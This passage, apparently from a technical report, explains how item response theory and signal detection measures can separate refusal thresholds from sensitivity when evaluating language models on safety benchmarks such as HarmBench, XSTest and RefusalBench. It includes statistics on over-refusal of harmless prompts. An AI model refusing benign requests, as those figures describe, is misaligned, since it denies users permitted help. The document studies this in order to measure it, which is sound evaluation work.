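A single θ would hide the cancellation too. The number of refusals is the same and all the prompts have the same discrimination, so the estimate doesn't change. Person fit, which measures how improbable a model's answers are given its θ, wouldn't detect it here either. At θ = 0, each prompt has a 50% chance of refusal, so every pattern of answers is equally probable. The evaluator has to compare the two domains directly. With 50 prompts in each, the fitted item response model predicts 25 refusals per domain with a standard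 deviation of 3.5, but the new version would refuse about 13 prompts in one domain and 37 in the other. Separate θ estimates or refusal rates for each domain would also show the difference.

On HarmBench, similar averages seem to hide differences between developers, much as they can between versions. In Stewart and colleagues' data, the OpenAI models passed 86.6% of items on average and the Anthropic models passed 88.9%. But when the researchers compared models of equal estimated ability, 94 of the 398 items differed between developers at the 5% significance level, where about 20 would be expected by chance. The stricter cutoff, which allows for the number of items tested, left the 13 items mentioned earlier. Because the comparison matches models on their overall estimate, items that favor one developer must roughly balance items that favor the other. The evidence is weaker than the count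 of 94 suggests, since models from one developer share training methods and are not independent cases.

### A change of prompts

Evaluators replace prompts as tests become too easy or leak into training data. Suppose the old version of a model, with threshold t = 0, refuses 73% of a set of prompts with severity s = 0.5. The evaluators then switch to prompts with s = 1.5, and a new version with t = 1 also refuses 73%, because s − t is 0.5 in both cases. It would have refused only 27% of the old prompts. If the threshold had stayed at 0, the model would have refused 95% of the new prompts, and the developer might have reported a safety improvement when only the prompts had changed.

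Here a single θ does reveal what the rate hides. If all the prompts in a set have the same known s and a, the threshold follows from the rate R as

t = s − (1/a) × ln(R/(1 − R)).

This gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 for the new version and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the old version. When prompts vary in severity, the usual estimate of θ serves the same purpose.

An adaptive test matches its prompts to each model, so a strict model and a lenient one may both refuse about half of what they receive. The refusal rate on such a test is almost useless for telling which model is stricter, and the estimate of θ depends mainly on which prompts each model received.

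The correction depends on accurate calibration. If the anchor items place the new prompts half a unit too high on the scale, the new version's threshold will also come out half a unit too high. An evaluator who still has access to the old version can avoid this risk by running both versions on both sets of prompts. The item response model is more useful when the developer has withdrawn the old version, or when rerunning it would require expensive human grading.

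### Refusals that follow severity less closely

A model can also become worse at distinguishing mild requests from severe ones while its threshold stays in the same place. To describe this, the curve needs a slope k that belongs to the language model:

P(refuse) = σ(k(s − t)).

The table shows the chance of refusal on prompts at three levels of severity. The "original" model has k = 2 and t = 0. Two of the others have a different threshold, and the last has a different slope.

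| Severity of prompt | Original | More lenient, t = 1 | Stricter, t = −1 | Flatter, k = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s = −2 | 2% | 0.2% | 12% | 27% |
| s = 0 | 50% | 12% | 88% | 50% |
| s = 2 | 98% | 88% | 99.8% | 73% |
| Average | 50% | 33% | 67% | 50% |

The original model and the flatter one have the same refusal rate and the same threshold. But the flatter model refuses 27% of the mild prompts and answers 27% of the severe ones, compared with about 2% of each for the original. You can't tell from the overall refusal rate that the flatter model is both more annoying and more dangerous.

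The 2PL has no parameter for this difference. Its slope, a, belongs to the prompt and is the same for every language model. If the analyst calibrated these prompts on models like the original, each prompt has a = 2, and the flatter model gets θ = 0 because it refuses the number of prompts predicted for θ = 0. The fitted curves then predict refusal rates of 2%, 50% and 98%, while the observed rates are 27%, 50% and 73%. The difference appears only as this misfit. If the calibration includes many flatter models, the estimates of a will fall, and the prompts will appear less informative about every language model.

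Other fields give each respondent a slope. Psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli, fits a separate curve to each person's judgments. As *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) explains, the curve usually has a threshold, a scale parameter for the person's sensitivity, and two lapse rates that set its floor and ceiling. The paper simulates people who pay closer attention as the reward for a correct judgment grows. Their fitted threshold stays at about 0.5 while their sensitivity rises, the reverse of the flatter-model case.

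*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) does something similar for AI abilities. It plots each model's success rate against the level of the items on one dimension and fits a separate curve for each model, with its own position and slope. A steep slope means the dimension predicts the model's successes well. For refusals, the dimension would be severity, and the slope would measure how closely the model's refusals follow severity.

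An evaluator of refusals needs severity ratings that don't depend on models' responses, just as psychophysicists know how bright a light is before anyone looks at it. If the evaluator instead uses severity locations fitted to the calibrating models' refusals, a prompt whose hidden danger those models miss would get too low a severity. A model that correctly detects the danger and refuses would then have a flatter refusal curve, which would make it look less sensitive to severity.

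In the blank-image experiment, Pixtral's refusals of harmful requests fell by half, while its refusals of harmless ones hardly changed. The image made the model worse at telling them apart, so this result is closer to a loss of sensitivity than to a moved threshold. Signal detection theory measures sensitivity separately from the threshold, which it calls the criterion, and *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses it to study refusals on HarmBench and XSTest.

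*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports an almost flat curve for OLMo-3, an open model, on requests whose harm lies in the user's intent. Across four levels of increasing severity, the model refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of them. These percentages probably come from very few requests, since one refusal out of six would give 17%. When a model refuses so rarely at every level, a shallow slope and a very high threshold fit the data about equally well.

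### How much a single θ adds

For two versions tested on the same prompts, θ can add little to the refusal rate. Under the Rasch model it adds nothing, since θ depends only on the number of refusals, as shown earlier. Statisticians say that the count is sufficient for θ. Once an evaluator knows that a model refused r prompts, the chance that it refused a particular set of them no longer involves θ:

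P(pattern | r refusals) = e^(Σ xs) / Σ e^(Σ xs),

where the outer sum in the denominator runs over all patterns with r refusals.

Suppose a model receives only the bomb-making request at s = 4 and the locked-phone request at s = 0.5, and refuses exactly one of them. The formula gives a 97% chance that it refused the bomb request, whatever its threshold. A model that instead explains how to build the bomb and refuses to help with the phone has behaved in a rare and alarming way, but it gets the same θ as a model that refuses only the bomb request. The pattern of its answers is strong evidence that the scale doesn't describe it well, but θ doesn't reflect that pattern.

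θ and the refusal rate can diverge more under the 2PL, because its θ estimate depends on a count of refusals weighted by each prompt's discrimination. For example, given 20 prompts with b = 0, half with a = 2 and half with a = 0.5, one model might refuse only the ten with high discrimination and another only the other ten. Both have a refusal rate of 50%, but with the usual normal prior their θ estimates are 0.74 and −0.74. Such extreme patterns are unlikely in practice, and most models that refuse many prompts also have a high weighted count.

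This explains much of the close agreement that Spagliardi and colleagues found between θ and ordinary scores. They took it as a sign that the item response model extends the ordinary score coherently, which it does, but the agreement follows largely from the mathematics. A Rasch model would have given a correlation of exactly 1 on any complete set of answers, even answers to a meaningless test. Their correlations of 0.97 or more still leave some room for disagreement. Among 77 models, a correlation of 0.97 means that the two rankings typically differ by about five places, though many of those places may separate models with nearly identical scores.

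The MultiJail study by Zhang, Patel and colleagues seems at first to show a larger gain. It paired configurations from different models whose overall failure rates were within one percentage point of each other. θ still differed within these pairs by 0.465 on average, compared with 0.044 for configurations of the same model. So θ appears to separate models that have nearly the same failure rate.

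Two features of the study explain at least part of this gap. Most of the models had failure rates of only a few per cent, and at rates that low, a difference of one percentage point is large on the logit scale (from 3% to 4% is 0.3 logits). The item response model also has separate terms for each language, with English as the reference, so θ mainly describes how a model behaves in English. If one model fails more often in English and another fails more often in Swahili, their θ estimates will differ even when their overall failure rates are the same. This difference is useful to know, but it comes from estimating languages separately, and a table of failure rates by language would show it too.

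A model's individual answers contain information that θ leaves out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that a 40-item test could not tell apart on any of their eight test sets. The two models in a pair still gave different scored answers to a median of 1,052 items, about 21% of the total. The models are therefore not interchangeable, but this doesn't show that their thresholds differ by topic, because the 2PL itself predicts many disagreements between equally strict models. If two models each have an 88% chance of refusing a prompt, they will disagree on it 21% of the time. To find a hidden change of threshold, an evaluator has to check whether the disagreements cluster in particular domains or at particular levels of severity.

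### The spread among the safest models

Spagliardi and colleagues claim that θ separates models more finely than safety scores do. This is easiest to check on Anthropic Red Team, a set of human-written attacks on which 67 of the 77 models had safety scores above 0.95. The θ estimates for those 67 models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, so two models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 could differ by nearly five units in θ.

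Part of this spread comes from the change of scale. With 1,000 prompts, a score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe answers and a score of 0.999 means one. These counts show that the models differ, even without an item response model. Converting the two scores to logits gives 3.1 and 6.9, a gap of 3.8. The percentages look similar only because readers focus on the safe answers.

The gap of 4.9 between the two ends is also much larger than the standard error at either end. The most probable θ satisfies θ = Σ a(x − P). If the relevant discriminations are about 1, the fitted curves therefore predict about seven unsafe answers for the top model, although it gave only one, because the normal prior pulls θ towards zero. The information from these prompts is then about 7, and adding 1 for the prior gives a standard error of 1/√8, or 0.35. Discriminations of 0.5 or 2 would give standard errors of about 0.5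 or 0.25, respectively. At the lower end, where there are many more unsafe answers, the standard error is closer to 0.15.

The fitted θ can separate groups of models near the top, but a ranking of all 67 would mostly reflect noise. The models span 4.9 units, so the average gap between neighboring models is 0.07, well below the standard error. A judge that wrongly marks 0.5% of safe answers as unsafe would also add about five unsafe answers to every model's total, enough to obscure the difference between one real failure and three.

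A unit of θ here is a distance on the fitted scale and shouldn't be read as one standard deviation among the models. If the θ estimates followed the standard normal distribution that the prior assumes, about 12% of them would exceed 1.19. In this set, at least 87% do. The pool's average must therefore lie well above zero, so we can infer little from "five units" about how unusual the top model is.

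### Refusal rates by severity band

An evaluator can detect many of these changes without fitting an item response model. They can sort the prompts into severity bands before testing, calculate the refusal rate in each band, and plot one line per model. A sideways shift in the line suggests a new threshold, while a shallower line suggests that refusals follow severity less closely. The four columns of the table of chances above are examples. Plotting each domain separately will also reveal changes that cancel out when domains are combined.

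*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to protein design. It contains 47 groups of three prompts. The prompts in each group request the same task, such as designing a protein that binds to a given target, and differ only in the target. The target is an ordinary human protein in the benign version, comes from a dangerous pathogen in the borderline version, and comes from an organism or toxin under the tightest controls in the "dual-use" version. Official lists and database labels determine each prompt's tier, so the tiers don't depend on what any language model refuses. Keeping the task constant also limits the effect of wording.

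They asked 19 models each question five times, and overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. They measured how well each model distinguished the tiers with Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on prompts a model should refuse minus the rate on prompts it should answer. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but only the seventh-highest overall refusal rate. Treating more refusals as a sign of better safety would therefore rank six models above the one that distinguished the tiers best.

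The tiers describe the target better than the danger of an answer. A protein that binds to a bacterial toxin could help detect or neutralize it, so refusing a dual-use prompt isn't always the right response. The lines can also reflect factors outside the language model. Weidener and colleagues attribute the high refusal rates of Anthropic's models mainly to how its API handles requests, because 99.8% of those refusals carried the same policy code.

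J can also fall because the threshold moved, even if the model judges risk as well as before. For prompts at s = −2 and s = 2 with a slope of 2, moving the threshold from 0 to −2 cuts J from 0.96 to 0.50, because the model already refuses nearly all the severe prompts and starts refusing half of the mild ones. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting dual-use prompts, but that drop alone doesn't show that the model had become worse at judging risk. The full plot gives the rates for all three tiers, so a reader can at least see whether the extra refusals are on benign prompts and whether the dual-use rate was already near its ceiling.

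A different test with the same name, *RefusalBench* (2025), measures whether models decline to answer questions when the source documents they receive are flawed, so it concerns reliability rather than harm. When the flaws were slight, GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the questions and o4-mini refused 17.8%. The two models refused at similar rates when the flaws were severe, so an evaluation that used only that severity band would have found almost no difference between them.

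The line in a banded plot will look flatter than the model's real curve if raters put prompts in the wrong bands or if a band covers a wide range of severity. For example, suppose a band contains two prompts with a slope of 2, one a unit above the band's center and one a unit below. Their average curve is about as steep at its midpoint as the curve of a single prompt with a slope of 0.84. This flattening affects all models that answer the same prompts, so comparing two models' lines is safer than relying on the slope of either one.

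An analyst can combine the plot's respondent slopes with the explanatory item response model described earlier. For model m and a prompt with severity rating h,

logit P(refuse) = α_m + k_m·h + u_j,

where α_m sets the height of the model's line, k_m is its slope, and u_j is the prompt's residual, as before. On the severity scale, the threshold is −α_m/k_m. This model can compare versions that answered different prompts, and it takes account of prompts that are unusually easy or hard to refuse for their severity. The estimated threshold becomes very uncertain when k_m is close to zero, as it would be for OLMo-3 above.

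When both versions have answered the same few hundred prompts and the severity ratings are good, the plot will usually show the same changes as the item response model, with fewer assumptions. It needs no pool of calibrating models, and anyone can check it by counting refusals. The item response model is more useful when the prompts differ between versions or when the evaluator needs to know where on the scale to add prompts.

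## Separating threshold from sensitivity with signal detection measures

If an evaluator sorts prompts into only two bands, harmful and harmless, each model's line in the banded plot has just two points. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, turns those two refusal rates into a sensitivity and a criterion. Let H be the refusal rate on the harmful set and F the refusal rate on the harmless one. Then

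d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½(z(H) + z(F)),

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a rate of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1.

The theory assumes that each request produces some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when this amount passes a cutoff. Within each set, the amounts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, and the criterion, c, is the cutoff's position relative to the midpoint between them. A model with a lower c refuses more readily. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* calls the standard deviation of 1 essentially arbitrary, so the unit is a convention, as it is for θ.

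Suppose a new version of a model refuses 98% of harmful prompts, up from 95%. The table shows two versions that fit this description.

| Version | H | F | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| Stricter | 98% | 20% | 2.90 | −0.61 |
| More sensitive | 98% | 5% | 3.70 | −0.20 |

The stricter version separates the two sets about as well as the original, and it refuses more harmful prompts only because it refuses more prompts in both sets. The more sensitive version has almost the same criterion as the original but refuses more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones. An evaluator with only the harmful set could not tell these two versions apart.

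A criterion of 0 means that the model answers harmful prompts as often as it refuses harmless ones, which isn't necessarily the best policy. If the theory's assumptions hold, the least costly criterion is

c = ln(β)/d′, where β = (harmless requests × cost of refusing one) / (harmful requests × cost of answering one).

Suppose users send 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one. If answering a harmful request is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, β is 10, and a model with d′ = 2.9 should have c = 0.79. If it is 10,000 times as bad, c should be −0.79.

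### How system prompts move the criterion

Gupta and Tanwisuth used these measures in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* to study the effects of system prompts. They wrote eight families of system prompts, each with a different priority, such as preventing harm (the Refuse family) or helping directly (the Answer family). Each family had three levels of clarity: a vague instruction, an explicit one, and an explicit one with a default for doubtful cases. They wrote three wordings for each combination, for a total of 72 system prompts.

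The researchers gave these prompts to 13 models. Ten open-weight models answered 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from HarmBench and XSTest under every system prompt. The researchers calculated d′ and c for each combination of model, family and clarity, and used a regression to see which of the three factors mattered. The table gives partial η², the share of the variation that a factor explains after the regression has accounted for the other two.

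| Factor | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Family of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

The average c was 0.302 under Refuse prompts and 0.553 under Answer prompts. With the average d′ of about 2.37, a model would refuse 81% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones under Refuse prompts, compared with 74% and 4% under Answer prompts. All 13 models had a lower c under Refuse prompts. If the direction were random and the models were independent, all 13 would shift the same way about once in 4,000 times. Several models come from the same developers, so chance agreement is more likely than this figure suggests, but the result is still convincing.

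Clearer instructions also lowered the models' threshold for refusing. The average threshold, c, fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit prompts and 0.363 with explicit prompts that included a default. For 12 of the 13 models, c was lower with either kind of explicit prompt than with vague ones. Sensitivity hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, respectively).

The results for the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are much less certain. To save money, the researchers used only 28 to 30 XSTest requests for each. The 28 that all 13 models responded to included just eight unsafe ones. Suppose a model refused all eight under all three wordings of a system prompt. If it instead answered one of them under all three wordings, its d′ would be 0.97 lower and its c 0.49 higher. That is about twice the average gap between Refuse and Answer prompts.

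With so few requests, even the correction for perfect scores matters. z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so analysts add half a refusal to the count and one request to the total:

H = (refusals + 0.5)/(requests + 1), and likewise for F.

A model that refused the eight unsafe requests and answered the 20 safe ones under all three wordings would get d′ = 4.45 and c = 0.17. It would look slightly lenient despite making no mistakes, because there were more safe requests than unsafe ones.

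However, the main finding doesn't depend on these three models. With only the ten open-weight models, prompt family had a partial η² of 0.063 for d′ and 0.360 for c. With all 13 models and the 28 shared requests, the figures were 0.060 and 0.215. Zhang and colleagues likewise found in their blank-image experiment that the criterion usually moved more than sensitivity.

The small effects on d′ are harder to interpret because Gupta and Tanwisuth counted clarifying questions and safe alternatives as non-refusals. Answering a dangerous request with a question does no harm yet, but it lowers the model's H. This may partly explain why d′ was lower under prompts that favored clarification (2.28) than under Answer prompts (2.46). The labels were also imperfect. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, was given only the answers. In a check of 105 answers from the frontier models, its labels matched a human rater's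 on 18 of 21 refusals but only 5 of 27 safe alternatives, and it labelled six of those 27 as refusals.

### The link to item response models

The previous section gave each language model its own slope, k, as well as a threshold, t. To connect that curve to signal detection, replace the logistic function with the normal distribution function, Φ:

P(refuse) = Φ(k(s − t)).

This change is small, since Φ(x) and σ(1.7x) differ by at most about one percentage point. The earliest item response models also used the normal curve, as *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* (2010) explains.

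Now suppose that all the harmful prompts have severity s₁ and all the harmless ones have severity s₀. Applying z to both refusal rates undoes Φ:

z(H) = k(s₁ − t) and z(F) = k(s₀ − t).

Substituting these into the definitions of d′ and c gives

d′ = k(s₁ − s₀) and c = k(t − m), where m = (s₁ + s₀)/2.

Sensitivity is the model's slope multiplied by the gap between the two sets. The criterion is the slope multiplied by the distance from the midpoint of the sets to the model's threshold.

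Because both formulas contain k, c can change when the threshold doesn't. With s₀ = −1, s₁ = 1 and t = 0.5, a model with k = 1 refuses 69% of harmful prompts and 7% of harmless ones, so d′ is 2 and c is 0.5. If k falls to 0.5, the rates become 60% and 23%, d′ falls to 1 and c falls to 0.25. The model looks readier to refuse, but it still has an even chance of refusing a prompt at s = 0.5. Dividing c by d′ removes the slope:

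t = m + (s₁ − s₀) × c/d′.

The ratio c/d′ is 0.25 in both cases. When d′ has changed noticeably, an evaluator should check this ratio before concluding that the threshold has moved.

The same decomposition comes out of an ordinary regression. *SDT GLM*, a set of notes on the algebra, starts from

z(P) = β₀ + β₁X,

where X is 1 for a signal (here, a harmful prompt) and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β₁ is d′. The notes measure the criterion from the center of the non-signal curve, which makes it −β₀. With X coded as ½ and −½ instead, −β₀ is the c used here. Apart from the normal curve, this is the model with respondent slopes from the end of the previous section, with two levels of severity and no residuals for individual prompts.

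The standard 2PL has no k, so it predicts the same d′ for every language model if each set is uniform and the prompts in both sets have the same discrimination. Gupta and Tanwisuth's data don't fit this prediction. Among the ten models that answered the same 850 requests, d′ ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 3.02 for Gemma-4-31B. If discrimination differs between the sets, or the prompts differ within them, d′ can vary under the 2PL too, but only with the model's threshold. Two models with the same threshold would still have the same d′, so a single θ couldn't represent any difference in sensitivity between equally strict models.

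### A criterion for deciding whether to act

An agent deciding whether to act can be too reluctant or too eager, much as a model can refuse too much or too little. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models with nearly equal accuracy on When2Call, a test of when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

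To measure the criterion on a common scale, Dong and colleagues built 1,880 questions about physical situations. A typical one describes a very dry room and asks whether using a humidifier would be wise. The answer is yes, but it would be no if the room were wet. Language models annotated the direction and strength of each tool's effect. A fixed rule then scored the evidence from −3 to 3 by how much closer the tool would bring the situation to normal. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's rate of "yes" answers against this score. The slope measures sensitivity, and the score at which the curve crosses 50% is the criterion.

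The criterion from this curve was almost exactly

−0.09 + 3.22 × c/d′,

with a correlation of 0.999. Here −0.09 is the midpoint between the average scores of the helpful and harmful actions, and 3.22 is the distance between those averages. These are m and s₁ − s₀ in the formula for t above, so the formula works well on real answers too.

Of the 44 open models tested, 21 had a well-determined criterion (c) with their reasoning mode off, and 18 of those were reluctant to act. The table shows how sensitivity (d′) and c correlated with 18 models' results on four other benchmarks.

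| Benchmark | What counts as acting | Sensitivity | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFCL | Calling a listed function | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| QuestBench | Saying there is enough information to answer | 0.69 | −0.02 |
| When2Call | Choosing a tool call over three other replies | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| When2Tool | Saying that a tool is needed | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Sensitivity carried over to three of the four benchmarks, but the criterion carried over poorly. The criterion's only sizeable correlation, on BFCL, fell to 0.21 without three of the models. A model biased against acting on one benchmark may therefore be biased toward acting on another, although 18 models are too few to rule out a modest correlation.

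Dong and colleagues warn that a criterion calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on each benchmark's mix of examples. In the formula c = k(t − m), a different mix changes m. This can reorder models only because their slopes differ. If all models had the same slope, every c would shift by the same amount and the correlation would not change.

The comparison was also between two different measures, a crossing point, which behaves like c/d′, and plain c. Even on the same questions, these measures ranked the models only moderately alike (rank correlation 0.77), so using different measures probably lowered the correlations somewhat. Some models also preferred the word "No" itself. The researchers reversed the questions so that "No" meant acting, and found that this preference explained most of the apparent reluctance of four of the 16 models they tested.

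Changes within a model carried over much better. The researchers shifted the internal activations of copies of four models towards acting, then trained the original models to imitate those copies. Across six other benchmarks, c moved towards acting in all 23 usable model-benchmark pairs, and sensitivity was nearly unchanged. If refusals behave similarly, a change in c between two versions of a model is more likely to hold up on new prompts than a ranking of different models by c. Nobody has tested this for refusals, and the training was designed to move the criterion generally, which an ordinary update may not do.

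### Treating each set as uniform

In *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, Bradley and Massof (2019) explain that signal detection usually works with stimuli at known locations, while item response theory estimates unobservable locations. A two-set refusal test has only two labels in place of known locations, and prompts with the same label can differ greatly in harm. For example, a two-set test would reduce the five levels of harm in Gondil's request set to two.

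Variation within a set can make a pure change of threshold look like a change in sensitivity. If severities in a set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation v, then

z(refusal rate) = k(μ − t)/√(1 + k²v²).

If v is the same in both sets, d′ and c shrink by the same factor, which barely distorts comparisons between versions. Comparisons can mislead when one set varies more than the other. Suppose k is 1, the harmless prompts all lie at −2, and the harmful ones have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Moving the threshold from 0 to −1 raises H from 87% to 95% and F from 2% to 16%. The criterion falls from 0.45 to −0.33, as it should, but d′ also falls, from 3.11 to 2.66. An evaluator might conclude that the new version is worse at recognizing harm, when only its threshold has changed.

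Like the refusal rate, d′ and c depend on the choice of prompts. More flagrant harmful prompts raise d′ and lower c, so the two measures are suited to comparing models on the same prompts. Evaluators can't use them to place a new prompt on the severity scale or to identify prompts that a model handles unusually. Opposite changes in two domains can cancel out in c, as they can in the overall refusal rate, unless the evaluator calculates c separately for each domain.

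Signal detection measures don't require a pool of calibrating models. A developer with two versions of one model can calculate d′ and c for both from four refusal rates, and adding other models to the comparison won't change these values.

It is possible to combine the approaches by adding a residual u for each prompt:

z(P) = d′X − c + u, with X = ½ for harmful prompts and −½ for harmless ones.

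Psychologists have fitted models of this kind to memory tests in which people say whether they have seen a face or word before. Each person has a sensitivity and a criterion, and each face or word has a location. But each test in those studies had more than a thousand respondents, and estimating u for every refusal prompt would again require a pool of language models.

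## Comparing model versions, instructions and languages on one scale

After estimating each prompt's difficulty and discrimination from the responses of a pool of language models, an evaluator can use those estimates to measure a model outside the pool. The evaluator can also compare versions released a year apart, one model under different instructions, or answers in different languages. Each comparison assumes that the prompts have the same difficulty and discrimination in both conditions, and checking this assumption takes most of the effort.

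### Placing a new version on an old scale

The simplest method keeps every a and b fixed and has four steps:

1. Give both versions prompts from the same calibration.
2. Estimate θ for each version.
3. Divide the difference by its standard error.
4. Check whether any prompts changed much more, or much less, than the difference in θ predicts.

The third step uses

z = (θ_new − θ_old) / √(SE_new² + SE_old²).

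If θ falls from 0.4 to −0.3 between versions and both standard errors are 0.2, z is about −2.5, a drop that chance would rarely produce. The normal prior shrinks the difference between the two estimates, so it is best left out unless one version refused every prompt.

The formula also assumes that the two versions are no more alike than any other pair of models with the same θ values. They usually share many quirks, so if both have been given the same prompts, the evaluator can get a more sensitive test by counting the responses that switched between refusal and answer. Suppose 30 refusals became answers and 10 answers became refusals. If both directions were equally likely, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3, so the observed difference of 20 gives a z of 3.2. Using the same prompts also means that an error in a prompt's b affects both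 versions in much the same way and largely cancels, which doesn't happen with different prompts.

In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) built one fixed Rasch scale from 293 harmful prompts and another from 299 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, using 40 sampled answers per prompt from each of nine open models. When they removed one model and refitted, the difficulty of a typical harmful prompt moved by 0.12 logits, and one shift in twenty was larger than 0.44. These shifts largely averaged out over the whole set, so the removed model's θ never moved by more than 0.03.

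Wang and colleagues then tested five models from other families. Three were stricter on harmful prompts than all nine calibrating models, whose θ ranged from −0.76 to 1.05. The strictest, Falcon-H1R-7B, had a θ of 3.60, in a part of the scale with few informative prompts. The researchers therefore generated about 50 prompts that Falcon refused roughly half the time, and gave them to the nine original models to estimate the prompts' difficulties. With these prompts included, Falcon's θ fell to 3.28. The reported standard error of 0.03 is far too small to account for that change, because its calculation assumes that the difficulties are exact and the Rasch curve is correct.

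### Linking separate calibrations

Sooner or later an evaluator will want to recalibrate with newer models and prompts. The second calibration has its own zero and unit, so its numbers need converting to the old scale:

θ* = Aθ + B, b* = Ab + B, a* = a/A.

This conversion leaves every prediction unchanged. The evaluator finds A and B from the anchor items. A simple method is to choose the values that give the anchors the same mean and standard deviation of difficulty on both scales. With the Rasch model, A is 1, and B is the anchors' average old difficulty minus their average new difficulty.

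Two versions of a scale can differ in their unit as well as their zero point. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compares two versions of a benchmark, from the evaluator METR, of how long a task AI systems can complete. For seven systems measured on both versions, the best-fitting line on a logarithmic scale had a slope of 1.21, with a confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A slope of 1 would mean that only the zero point had moved, so the unit had probably changed too. The paper recommends deliberately choosing the systems or items shared by both versions to span the range of earlier scores and different model families.

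Models can also link separately calibrated parts of a benchmark, as in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), where every model answers every item. For refusals, the evaluator would send the new prompts to models from the old pool. This works only if those models are still available and haven't changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one endpoint's TruthfulQA scores differed from its scores two months earlier on 33.6% of items, when they expected 2.0% from ordinary variation.

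A and B are estimates too, and their errors affect every converted number. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) draws many plausible sets of item parameters and repeats the link for each one, so the spread of the results includes the uncertainty of the link. The method also gives more weight to anchors with more responses.

### How a bad anchor moves every model

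Suppose an evaluator calibrates the Rasch model on older models and again on newer ones. The newer models now help people who are locked out of their phones, but otherwise behave exactly as the older ones did. The evaluator links the two calibrations with four anchors, including the phone request. The values in the table are invented.

| Anchor | b, old calibration | b, new calibration | New b after linking | Apparent change |
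| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening a locked phone | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | +1.5 |
| An ambiguous scene for a crime novel | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Tracking a partner's location | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Mixing household cleaners | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

The anchors' average difficulty was −0.5 in the old calibration and is 0 in the new one, so B is −0.5. The evaluator subtracts half a unit from every new difficulty and every new θ. This moves an average new model from θ = 0 to θ = −0.5, so its refusal threshold appears to have risen by half a unit. The evaluator would report that the newer models are more lenient in general, although they have changed on only one request. The last column also understates the change on the phone request and shows changes on three prompts that stayed the same.

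Using the median difference instead of the mean would give B = 0, the right answer. More anchors also help, since one bad anchor among 40 would move the scale by only 0.05. But a developer who changes a policy on phones will probably change the answers to many phone requests, so anchors should come from many topics.

The same thing can happen with fixed parameters. In the earlier four-prompt example, answering the phone request instead of refusing it lowered θ by one unit.

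### Testing individual prompts

The phone request shows differential item functioning (DIF) because old and new models of equal strictness have different chances of refusing it. A difference in overall refusal rates is not DIF, because one group may be stricter. The test has to compare models with the same θ, as Stewart and colleagues did for developers.

One common method fits a regression to each prompt:

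logit P(refuse) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG,

where G is 0 for the old group and 1 for the new one. If β₃ is zero and β₂ is not, the prompt has become easier or harder to refuse by the same amount at every strictness. This is called uniform DIF. If β₃ is not zero, the prompt's discrimination has changed, and the size of the difference depends on θ. Another method, the Mantel-Haenszel test, sorts respondents into bands with similar total scores and compares the odds of refusal within each band.

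Both methods match models on an estimate of strictness, θ, that may be based partly on prompts that have changed. Analysts therefore often remove the flagged prompts, re-estimate θ from the rest and test again, until the list of flagged prompts stays the same. This procedure, called purification, works well when most prompts haven't changed. If most have changed in the same direction, it may keep the changed prompts as anchors and flag the others.

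With only two versions and one answer to each prompt, no test can establish DIF for a single prompt. The evaluator can instead sample repeated answers or test groups of related prompts. For example, suppose θ fell by 0.5 between versions, and the old version refused 80% of the time on a drug question with a = 2. The fall in θ lowers the predicted log-odds of refusal by 1, which gives a refusal rate of 60%. If the new version refuses only 30% of the time, a drop of about 1.2 logits remains unexplained. When testing hundreds of prompts, the evaluator should also allow for the few that will look this unusual by chance.

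### Anchors that leak into training data

Developers can accidentally spoil an anchor by training on it. Many refusal test sets are public, so a new version may have learned to refuse their exact wording without becoming stricter about similar requests.

In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) studied this problem on four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. They first tried to compare models that could have seen a benchmark in training with models that couldn't. This failed because newer models are both more capable and more likely to have seen the benchmark. In one set of 12 models, 9 of the 11 benchmarks had no unexposed models. A DIF test of old against new models on public refusal prompts would have the same problem.

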